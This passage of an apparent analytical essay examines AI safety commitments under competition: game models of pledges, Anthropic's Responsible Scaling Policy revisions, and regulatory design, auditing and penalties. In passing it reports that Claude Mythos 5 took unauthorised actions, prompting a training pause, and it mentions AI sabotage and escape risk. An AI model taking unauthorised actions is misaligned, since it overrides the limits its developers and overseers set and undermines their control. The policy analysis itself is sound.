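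Such a clause can also do harm before anyone uses it. In the earlier assurance game, a company should be careful only if it thinks its rival has more than a two-thirds chance of being careful. Suppose it puts that chance at 80 percent when the rival has a fixed rule. If the rival adds a loosening clause and seems to have a one in five chance of using it, the figure falls to 64 percent. The company's better choice in the game is now to cut corners, even though nobody has loosened a rule.

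The companies reply that a safeguard loses much of its value when others do not adopt it. OpenAI argues that a rival's unprotected release could raise the baseline risk and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk. Google DeepMind states that some protections would make society safer only if all relevant organisations provided similar ones. This is a good argument about misuse, but it barely applies when the danger comes from a fault in the company's own model.

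Writing the exception down also has an advantage. A company under pressure may abandon a fixed rule or quietly reinterpret it, whereas a clause with public conditions at least gives critics a standard for judging its conduct. That advantage is lost if the company can reach the same result through an ordinary internal review, as both OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks seem to allow. On balance, a loosening clause seems defensible for misuse if it has a fixed floor and someone outside the company checks the comparison with the rival, but OpenAI's clause meets neither condition.

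### Pledges that bind only if both sides accept

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a pledge between two companies that works like a threshold rule, because it takes effect only if both accept it. A company that breaks the pledge faces a penalty, but a company that never pledged can cut corners without one.

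The companies compete for a prize of 10,000 in a race of about 100 rounds. Being careful costs 1 a round. A careless company works one and a half times as fast, but a setback may wipe out everything it has earned. Two careful companies each earn an average of 51 a round, made up of 50 from their half of the prize and 1 from ordinary business. A careless company racing a careful one finishes sooner and takes the whole prize, so it earns about 152 a round if there is no setback. If the risk of a setback is 60 percent, that is worth 61 on average. The full set of payoffs at that risk is:

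| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Company cuts corners** | 61 | 31 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose the rival offers the pledge and will be careful only if the company accepts. If the company refuses, both cut corners and the company gets 31. If it accepts and keeps its word, it gets 51. Refusing no longer brings the 61 that the company could get by cutting corners while its rival was unconditionally careful.

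The company might still accept and then cheat. The model's penalty slows the cheat, but it also slows the company that imposes it. In the favourable case, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher wins the race. In the unfavourable case, the punisher loses as much speed as the cheat does, so it stops while the cheat still moves at 0.5.

Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 companies that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. When the risk was low, companies that openly refused to pledge did best. In the lower part of the 33 to 78 percent range, where private and collective interests conflict, the most successful companies pledged, kept their word and punished companies that cheated. At higher risks, companies that were careful without pledging became dominant. When punishment was inefficient, some companies pledged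 and then cheated.

The results were similar when an institution, rather than the partner, imposed the penalty, though a weaker penalty was less effective where interests conflict. Penalizing only companies that break a voluntary pledge has an advantage over penalizing all careless companies when the risk is low. At a 20 percent risk, two careless companies get about 62 each and two careful ones get 51, so penalizing everyone who cuts corners would make both worse off. With voluntary pledges, nobody has to know the risk in advance, because companies have no reason to pledge when both do better by being careless.

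Voluntary pledges therefore work in this model when both companies prefer mutual care, each can see whether the other keeps its word, and someone can punish a cheat without losing too much by doing so. Punishment is the difficult part for AI developers, because one company has few ways to slow another's research. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation or using legal contracts. Contracts seem more promising, because a court could decide whether a company had breached one.

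The model also leaves out harm to the public. A setback costs only the careless company's own earnings, so the carelessness that is "collectively" best at low risk is best only for the two companies. If a setback could injure other people, those people would want safeguards even at risk levels where neither company had a reason to pledge. The model is also limited to two companies. With three, one company's refusal might release the other two from being careful, even though they would have kept their promises to each other.

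In the two-company version, a refusal makes things worse for the public because a company that would have kept the pledge cuts corners when its partner declines. That reaction may not be necessary, since Han and colleagues found similar safety in a version where companies that pledge but do not punish stay careful whether or not the other side accepts. A company could likewise keep basic safeguards in all circumstances and make only the more expensive ones depend on a rival's pledge.

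## Revising a rule when competitors do not follow: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic adopted an arrangement of roughly this kind in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, the company had promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready. In the new version, it promises a basic set of safeguards whatever its competitors do, but its only firm promises to delay a model depend on where those competitors stand.

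### From one promise to two lists

The original policy matched safeguards to a model's abilities. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, which it first applied in May 2025, includes stronger protection against theft of a model's weights and filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this rule "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

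Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that language and put two lists side by side. One covers what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. The table summarizes both lists from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every developer |
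|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | keep ASL-3 protections or better | a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous |
| New types of weapon | extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on detection | safeguards that hold against well-funded attackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive assets | report on abilities, monitoring and risk | a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage |
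| AI that automates research | do ambitious security research, log and monitor all critical development work, test alignment | a strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and dangerous goals in the AI itself |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage, though it does not guarantee this. For AI that automates research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk.

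In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review on the GovAI blog, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard but weakened its promise of stronger ones later. For example, security good enough to stop a state from stealing the model weights is now only a recommendation to the industry.

The new policy added two kinds of document. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that do not bind the company. One goal was to build a system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters better than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, almost three months early. A company can evidently meet goals that carry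 no penalty, though Anthropic sets these goals itself and judges whether it has met them.

The policy has gone through nine versions:

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | tied safeguards to abilities, with a pause if they were not ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | made testing more flexible and widened the exception for careless competitors |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | added thresholds for weapons and AI research |
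| 2.2 | May 2025 | took sophisticated insiders out of the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | separated company plans from industry recommendations |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | redefined the threshold for new weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | redefined the threshold for automated research |

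Version 3.4 seems to be the latest. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still linked to it on 12 November, when the newest dated entry on Anthropic's policy page was a risk report from August. Another revision may be coming. *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* (UA.News), relaying a TechCrunch story, reported that Anthropic was considering an update to keep humans in control of how it develops its models.

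### The argument for the change

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) judged that the old policy had partly worked. The company had built better filters because of it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies within months. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and stronger models had arrived by the time the studies finished.

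Governments moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND had called its highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could force a pause.

These are practical reasons for revising a rule. In the policy itself, Anthropic gives a more general argument, which has three premises:

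1. The total risk of catastrophe depends on what all developers do.
2. If one developer pauses while others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful will set the pace.
3. A careful developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.

Total risk almost certainly depends on all developers, but one developer can still lower it alone, as the careful developer did in the opening example while its rival stayed careless. To justify dropping a promise to pause, Anthropic would need evidence about how much its own models contribute to the total.

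The claim about who sets the pace holds only if rivals are close behind, less careful and unwilling to slow down, and if Anthropic's presence at the front makes them slower or safer. There is good evidence that some rivals, such as the makers of the best open-weight models, are close behind and have weak safeguards, but much less evidence that Anthropic's presence restrains them. A lone pause can also reduce total risk while others pull ahead, as in Gan's model.

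Whether a company that falls behind loses its influence probably depends on how far behind it falls. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy a competitor's good practices, partly because recruits say those practices attracted them. He thinks this works best for the leader, but acknowledges that it also works to some extent for other companies, and that being ahead accelerates the field. Both concessions weaken the case against pausing. Safety research can also be done without building frontier models. METR builds none, yet according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal work. It needed Anthropic's permission, however, so this kind of research requires a frontier company that is willing to cooperate. It would help to know which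 safety research needs the newest models, and how long a company can go without them before its staff and customers leave.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if going ahead with inadequate safeguards would do less harm than falling behind. Anthropic does not compare these harms in its argument. As with OpenAI's adjustment clause, it is easier to show that going ahead would do less harm when the risk is misuse than when the model might escape control.

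Anthropic also wrote in February that the situation it feared, having to choose between its promise and its position in the race, "has not yet arisen", and it kept the sentence in July. It revised the policy because it forecast that it would face that choice, so the case for the change depends mostly on evidence about what competitors will do later.

### Three promises about competitors

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on competitors. The first two rows below apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated research.

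| Situation | Evidence Anthropic needs | What it promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is clearly in the lead | clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | yes, until it has the argument or loses its lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | strong evidence about every one of them | to match or exceed their overall protection | yes, until it does |
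| One competitor has a better safeguard | strong evidence that it is much better and would cost Anthropic no more | a significant effort to match it | not necessarily |

The firm duties to delay apply in two situations. If Anthropic is far ahead, it can wait without anyone overtaking it. If every close competitor is careful, waiting does not give the lead to a careless one.

Most realistic cases fall between these. Suppose four competitors are about to develop highly capable models. Three can show that they have contained the risk, but the fourth is careless. If Anthropic has no clear lead, neither duty applies. Anthropic would also be free to go ahead if all four were careful but one was so secretive that Anthropic could not get strong evidence of its safeguards. The second promise is in effect a threshold rule, and one careless or secretive company is enough to keep it from applying.

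Anthropic's promise to wait while it is in the lead also ends if it loses that lead. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, a fictional scenario on the forum LessWrong, imagines that the company has a two-month lead and finds that it cannot show its next model is safe. It has to delay, but only until it fixes the problem or its lead runs out. The delay costs it perhaps $2 billion a day in market value, or about $120 billion over the two months, and it probably tries the cheapest fixes first. The figures are invented, but Anthropic does decide for itself whether it still has a significant lead, and a company losing that much money would have a strong reason to conclude that it does not.

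Anthropic's promise to copy a competitor's better safeguards never requires a delay, and it doesn't oblige Anthropic to copy a safeguard that would burden it more than it burdened the competitor. Williams and Freund still consider the promise valuable because it pushes standards up, and they would like other companies to adopt it.

In the middle of the range, Anthropic has to use its judgement. Version 3.1 added that the company could pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy updates page that this was also true under version 3.0. The wording describes what Anthropic may do and intends to do, so nobody could accuse the company of breaking it by not pausing.

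If Anthropic thinks the whole industry is creating a high risk and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, its Risk Report must compare its safeguards with competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report. This process is stricter than OpenAI's clause, which leaves the decision to senior management, but it sets no level of risk above which Anthropic cannot go ahead.

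Some accounts of the change got this slightly wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Anthropic did not promise to continue in that case. Its duty to delay can also lapse before any competitor has released such a model, if one might soon develop it.

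### The threshold in practice

The promises to delay depend on whether a model counts as highly capable, which proved difficult to decide in 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to nine times as much computing power, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to 9 × 9, or 81 times as much.

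METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the models of that date posed a low risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold. The Indian Express gives METR's later estimate from benchmark scores as 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is too uncertain to settle whether a duty that begins at 2 applies.

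On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It did not say which models or when they would arrive. If one was imminent, the promise about being in the lead would apply as long as no competitor would soon have an equivalent. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, which might suggest a long lead. But the policy does not define "soon", and OpenAI could beat its target. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a promise from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish to publish a report on where the company stands against its policy.

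Anthropic slowed down that month and described the delay as voluntary. It postponed the start of its next model's early training by six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research projects continued, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model to improve the next generation. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident had prompted the delay.

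*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in an earlier pause, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before going back.

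Anthropic still paused after dropping its promise to pause, which is evidence against the view that the company will never let safety interfere with its business. But the pauses lasted weeks, and nobody knows what Anthropic would do if a safeguard took a year to build while competitors carried on.

### Whether the old promise was ever firm

Anthropic has described the policy as a "living document" that it would update as it learned more. The policy also had an exception for competitors from the start, as Williams and Freund explain in a footnote. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.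 In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle.

That is correct, but the revision also changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure about a competitor. It used to start from strong safeguards and need a reason to lower them, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and needs a reason to raise them. Suppose Anthropic has one close competitor and no clear lead, its own safeguards are not ready, and it acts on a belief about the competitor only when it is 90 percent sure.

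| Chance that the competitor is careful | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 percent | may go ahead | may go ahead |
| 10 to 90 percent | must pause | may go ahead |
| Above 90 percent | must pause | must delay until it matches the competitor |

Evidence about other developers, such as a published safety policy, rarely makes anyone 90 percent sure. The two versions would therefore lead to different results in most realistic cases, even though both were conditional.

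Anthropic had also changed the policy to fit its practice before. In 2024 it acknowledged that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it began to apply ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting around the filters, and that theft by a few employees would not change that danger much. Both explanations are reasonable, but a careful reader could have learned from them that Anthropic would amend a requirement it found too hard or not worth meeting.

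### The dispute over broken trust

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, acknowledges that its biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, he defends the change by arguing that even ASL-3 took great effort, the highest level of security is not currently possible, and sufficient regulation does not look likely. He thinks the earlier strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. A voluntary policy can be useful even if it is not binding, because governments find it easier to require a safeguard that several companies already use. California, New York and the European Union now require safety frameworks similar to the ones companies had been publishing.

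Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to view it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind when it had to pause. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that the added risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks, as it did. They prefer the third option because it is more honest than keeping a commitment the company would not follow.

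The temptation they describe is still there. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can still defend going ahead by arguing that doing so adds little to the risk, and it now has to argue this to its own board and trust. Anthropic also had a fourth option, which was to keep pausing as the default and make the exception harder to use, for example by requiring an outside reviewer to confirm that a competitor was careless. This would have kept the burden of proof on anyone arguing for going ahead, though it would not have solved the problem of safeguards that no company can build alone.

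Williams and Freund think an actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have moved governments to act, but a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies deployment will not have the same effect. They also think Anthropic could have made more promises that do not depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) is much less forgiving. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, making later trust and coordination harder both between AI companies and with governments. He credits the company for saying so before it had to act, but thinks it should still face the consequences. In his second post on the policy, he calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also cites Peter Wildeford, who thinks voluntary self-governance will have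 largely failed if Anthropic does not meet its own recommendations for the industry while it is in the lead.

The exception in the footnote only partly answers the charge that Anthropic broke a promise, because Anthropic had described the policy in bold terms in the main text and, as Williams and Freund note, failed to correct people who took the promise to be binding. People can reasonably rely on the prominent statement of a promise, particularly when the company benefits from their reliance.

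The argument continued into the autumn. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the revision among the reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, including the delay to Mythos, support for California's AI safety law and a dispute with the Defense Department over military uses of its models. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a lot. They are evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for safety, but the critics wanted to know whether it will keep its promises.

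Amodei has since written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. Amodei's statement has no threshold, evaluator or deadline, so it gives competitors even less to rely on than the old policy did.

### What the change cost in credibility

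Losing credibility is one downside of changing a rule, and Anthropic lost it before the change brought much benefit. No pause was due in February, so the new policy did not immediately free the company to do anything new. The company would benefit only if it later had to choose between pausing and keeping up with competitors.

Whether it was better to revise early depends on how likely Anthropic was to face that choice. As an invented example, suppose that announcing the change in advance does 10 units of harm, and breaking the promise in the middle of a race would do 25. If waiting had no other advantage, revising early would be better when the chance of facing the choice is above 10/25, or 40 percent. But while the old promise lasted, it also encouraged competitors to make similar ones. If that benefit was 3 units, the threshold rises to 13/25, or 52 percent. Anthropic thought the situation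 likely enough to prepare for, but did not publish an estimate.

The effect on competitors can be worked out in the same way as the effect of other evidence. Suppose a rival thought there was a 70 percent chance that Anthropic would hold back when doing so was expensive. It thinks a company that would hold back has a 30 percent chance of withdrawing its promise to pause, and a company that would not has an 80 percent chance. After the revision, its estimate falls to

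(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8),

or about 47 percent. That is below the two-thirds needed for care to be worthwhile in the earlier assurance game, so the rival now does better to cut corners.

Restraint that hurts a company's business can repair some of this. If the first kind of company had a 60 percent chance of delaying its next model by six weeks, and the second kind a 20 percent chance, the delay in November would raise the estimate to about 72 percent. But if the second kind had a 40 percent chance of delaying, perhaps to please regulators or fix its security, the estimate would rise only to 57 percent. A short delay is therefore weak evidence unless it hurts the business enough that a less careful company would avoid it.

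A voluntary delay also does little to restore confidence that Anthropic will keep to agreed terms. A competitor deciding how to behave next month may care only whether Anthropic will be careful, but one considering a formal agreement needs to know whether Anthropic would keep its word after its circumstances changed. The February revision is still the most relevant evidence on that question.

Other companies' promises may have lost credibility too. Many companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that these companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing more in return. It is hard to tell whether this has happened. Google DeepMind's April framework lets the company settle for matching its competitors' security, but DeepMind could have included that provision even if Anthropic had not revised its policy.

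Anthropic could have made the change less damaging by putting the exception for competitors in the main text in 2023. Fewer people would have relied on an unconditional pause, although the policy would also have put less pressure on other companies to match it. If Anthropic revises the policy again to address automated research, it could announce the new terms some months before they take effect and promise not to weaken them while a model they cover is in training. Competitors would then know that the rule would last at least until the next model was finished.

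## Setting rules as a regulator when some firms will not comply

Anthropic could rewrite its own policy when competitors did not follow it, but no company can rewrite a law, so competitors can rely on a legal limit for longer. A badly designed law also does harm for longer. Some developers will break the law or work where it does not apply. A regulator has to decide which firms to bind, how strict to be, how to punish violations and how quickly to introduce the rule. It also needs a plan for developers it cannot reach.

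### Whom to bind

An AI product usually passes through at least two firms. One builds a general-purpose model, and another adapts it for hospitals, law firms or banks. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety rule for the adapters can make the product less safe, even though they seem the natural firms to regulate because they handle the product last and know how people will use it.

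In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number. The developer first brings the product to safety level *x*, at a cost of *x*². The adapter then raises it to *y*, at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². Customers pay for safety, so the product earns *y*. Suppose the two firms split that revenue equally.

Without a rule, each extra unit of safety brings the adapter half a unit of revenue and costs it 2(*y* − *x*). The two are equal when the adapter adds 0.25, so it stops there. The developer knows that the adapter will add 0.25 whatever happens, does the same calculation and also adds 0.25. The product then has a safety of 0.5, and each firm earns a profit of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

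Now suppose products have a safety of 0.5 and the regulator forbids adapters to sell anything below 0.49. The developer can then stop all safety work, because the adapter must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. Supplying it costs the adapter 0.49² = 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so the adapter stays, for a profit of about 0.005. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49.

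A slightly weaker rule does more damage. The developer gains by doing nothing whenever half the required level is more than 0.1875, so any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to exactly what the law demands. The model's formulas give these results for an equal split:

| Required of developer | Required of adapter | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
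| nothing | nothing | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| nothing | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| nothing | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| nothing | 1 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | nothing | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule on adapters alone raises safety, but the developer then does just enough safety work to keep the adapter in business and takes all the profit. When the rule binds both firms, safety doubles and each earns a third more than it would without regulation. Each firm pays the full cost of its own safety work but gets only half the revenue from it, so both do too little. They could promise each other to do more, but the developer knows that the adapter, which moves last, would gain by breaking its promise. When the law requires both to do more, each can rely on the other, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

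Letting the firms renegotiate their shares does not solve the problem. In the paper's example with a requirement of 0.49, the firms agree on a new split once they know the rule, but safety still falls to 0.49. The developer's share of revenue rises from 50 to about 88 percent, and the adapter makes no profit.

In a fuller version of the game, the firms also invest in performance. Laufer and colleagues prove for a broad class of costs that if both firms would invest in safety and performance without regulation, at least one weak rule on adapters will backfire. They also solved one such game for 105,651 combinations of requirements. A rule that binds both firms can backfire when it falls mainly on the adapter, but a rule that binds only the developer does not.

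The model assumes that an adapter can make up for anything the developer leaves out. A firm selling medical software can check the AI's medical answers, but it can't stop thieves from stealing the weights from the developer. The regulator still has to impose rules on the developer for dangers like that. Every firm in the model either obeys the rule or leaves the market, so the results can help a regulator decide which firms a rule should cover, but not how to catch firms that break it.

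### How strict to be

Enforcement may be unnecessary if firms would be careful anyway. In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues identified a middle range of risk where private and collective interests conflict. This range follows from two comparisons.

Suppose a careless firm works *s* times as fast as a careful one but loses everything with probability *p*. The prize for finishing first is much larger than any income along the way. Two careful firms split the prize. Two careless firms also split it, but they get it *s* times as quickly and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. The firms are better off if both are careful when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*), or

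*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

To see whether a firm would choose care by itself, suppose it thinks its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful firm gets half the prize from a careful rival and almost nothing from a careless one, an average of one quarter. A careless firm gets the whole prize or half of it, an average of three quarters, which has to be multiplied by *s*(1 − *p*). Care is the better choice when

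*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

In the simulations, firms copy whatever earns the most, and they tend towards the choice that wins this second comparison. The two formulas divide the possible risks into three zones:

| Speed of a careless firm | Enforcement costs more than it gains | Enforcement is needed | Care arises unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | below 17 percent | 17 to 72 percent | above 72 percent |
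| 1.5 times | below 33 percent | 33 to 78 percent | above 78 percent |
| 2 times | below 50 percent | 50 to 83 percent | above 83 percent |
| 3 times | below 67 percent | 67 to 89 percent | above 89 percent |

In the middle zone, firms take more risks than is best for them as a group. This zone grows as more firms join the race, until firms are no longer careful without regulation, because one careless firm can take the prize from all the others. In a very long race, firms depend more on ordinary income, and most are careful without regulation. They can even take fewer risks than would be best for them as a group.

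Like the model of voluntary pledges, these zones leave out harm to the public. Suppose a setback also costs the public *h* times the value of the prize. A careless race is then worth 1 − *p* − *hp* prizes instead of 1 − *p*, and care is better for everyone together when *p* is above (1 − 1/*s*)/(1 + *h*). If careless firms are one and a half times as fast and the public loses nine times the prize, that threshold falls from 33 percent to 3.3 percent. The argument for leaving low-risk races alone is therefore good for products whose failures mainly hurt their makers, but weak for AI that could cause a catastrophe.

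### Sanctions, rewards and auditors

Where enforcement is needed, a regulator can penalise carelessness or reward care. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds both incentives to a model of a race to develop AI. In the model, a careful firm can slow down a careless rival or speed up a careful one, but doing so also slows it down somewhat.

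In the middle zone, sanctions usually reduced carelessness more than rewards did. They helped even when the punisher lost as much speed as the firm it punished. Sanctions strong enough to stop a careless firm completely made care the winning strategy throughout the zone. But at low risk, efficient sanctions also suppressed fast development that would have benefited the firms as a group.

Rewards did not have this side effect, but giving them must not slow the giver much. If a reward adds 1 to a careful partner's speed and takes 0.5 from the giver's, firms that give rewards can displace careless ones at risks above 67 percent, compared with 78 percent for careful firms that give none. Few firms keep giving rewards, because those that accept them without giving any do better. A regulator could avoid this problem by paying for the rewards itself.

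Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when the size of the risk is unknown, and that sanctions work better when the risk is known to be high. But the reward in their model is extra speed, which is a large part of the danger in Gan's model of the race to advanced AI. A regulator of frontier AI would do better to reward careful developers with something else, such as government contracts.

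Sanctions also require someone to find violations. A government without enough experts might license private auditors, but it may not be able to tell good auditors from poor ones. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models this problem. In its main example, good auditors detect 60 percent of careless firms but spend one unit more than poor auditors, which detect none. Some firms learn to be careful only when they see that their auditor is good.

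Paying auditors a bounty for each violation leaves good auditors worse off than poor ones, though it seems efficient because the government pays only for results. A good auditor makes these firms comply, so it finds no violations, earns no bounty and loses 1, while a poor auditor breaks even. Auditors then stop investing in good methods, and the firms become careless again.

The alternative is to pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if the auditor missed a violation. A good auditor whose firms behave then makes 0.2, while a poor auditor loses the payment and makes nothing. In the simulations, this led many, but not all, auditors in the middle zone to invest. The scheme starts slowly because a good auditor still loses money on firms that stay careless no matter who audits them.

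Bova et al. found that when the risk was uncertain, such a market balanced safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation did. But the government still has to discover the violations that auditors missed. Injured customers may reveal violations in an ordinary product, but the evidence may come much too late if a company uses a model only internally or if the model's worst failure would be a disaster. The government could instead re-examine a random sample of audited models, but it would need some experts of its own.

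### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a company gains *G* by breaking a rule. With probability *q* the regulator catches it and imposes a penalty *F*. Breaking the rule is then worth *G* − *qF* on average, and following it is worth 0, so compliance pays when

*qF* > *G*.

The penalties had to be more than 1 and 2 to change the prisoner's dilemma at the start, if every violation was punished. If the regulator catches only a quarter of violations, they have to be more than 4 and 8.

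Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, including those that declined to sign the voluntary code. The maximum fine is 3 percent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover above €500 million, that is about 11 days' turnover.

A company with a turnover of €10 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, faces a maximum fine of €300 million. If it can gain €200 million by releasing a model a month early without a required safeguard, the fine deters it only if the chance of punishment is above 200/300, or 67 percent. The chance is unlikely to be that high when outsiders cannot see the safeguard, especially if the company can argue that the rule's wording was ambiguous, as OpenAI did about its own policy.

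The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market. A six-month exclusion would cost the company €1 billion in revenue, minus what it saved by not serving those customers. Ignoring that saving, the total penalty including the maximum fine would be €1.3 billion, and a 15 percent chance of punishment would be enough. Any exclusion longer than about 1.8 months would cost this company more than the maximum fine.

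But the threat of exclusion only works if the company believes the Commission would carry it out. Exclusion would also deprive Europeans of the model, including people who use it to defend computer systems. In June 2026 the Commission reached an agreement to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, after Anthropic had told it that access needed American permission (PPC Land, 2026). A regulator that has to negotiate for a model may hesitate to ban its maker. If the company in the example expects to be excluded in only one out of ten cases where cheating is detected, the expected penalty on detection falls to €400 million, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises to 50 percent.

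The Act's penalties are much heavier, relative to revenue, for small companies that remain subject to it. A company with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to nine months' revenue. A developer with no European business or assets has little to fear from these penalties.

For a large company, better inspection is probably more useful than a higher maximum fine. Doubling the chance of detection raises the expected fine, *qF*, as much as doubling the fine does, and the regulator also learns which rules companies are breaking. A very high fine may exceed what a company can pay, and a regulator may be reluctant to impose it.

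### How to phase the rule in

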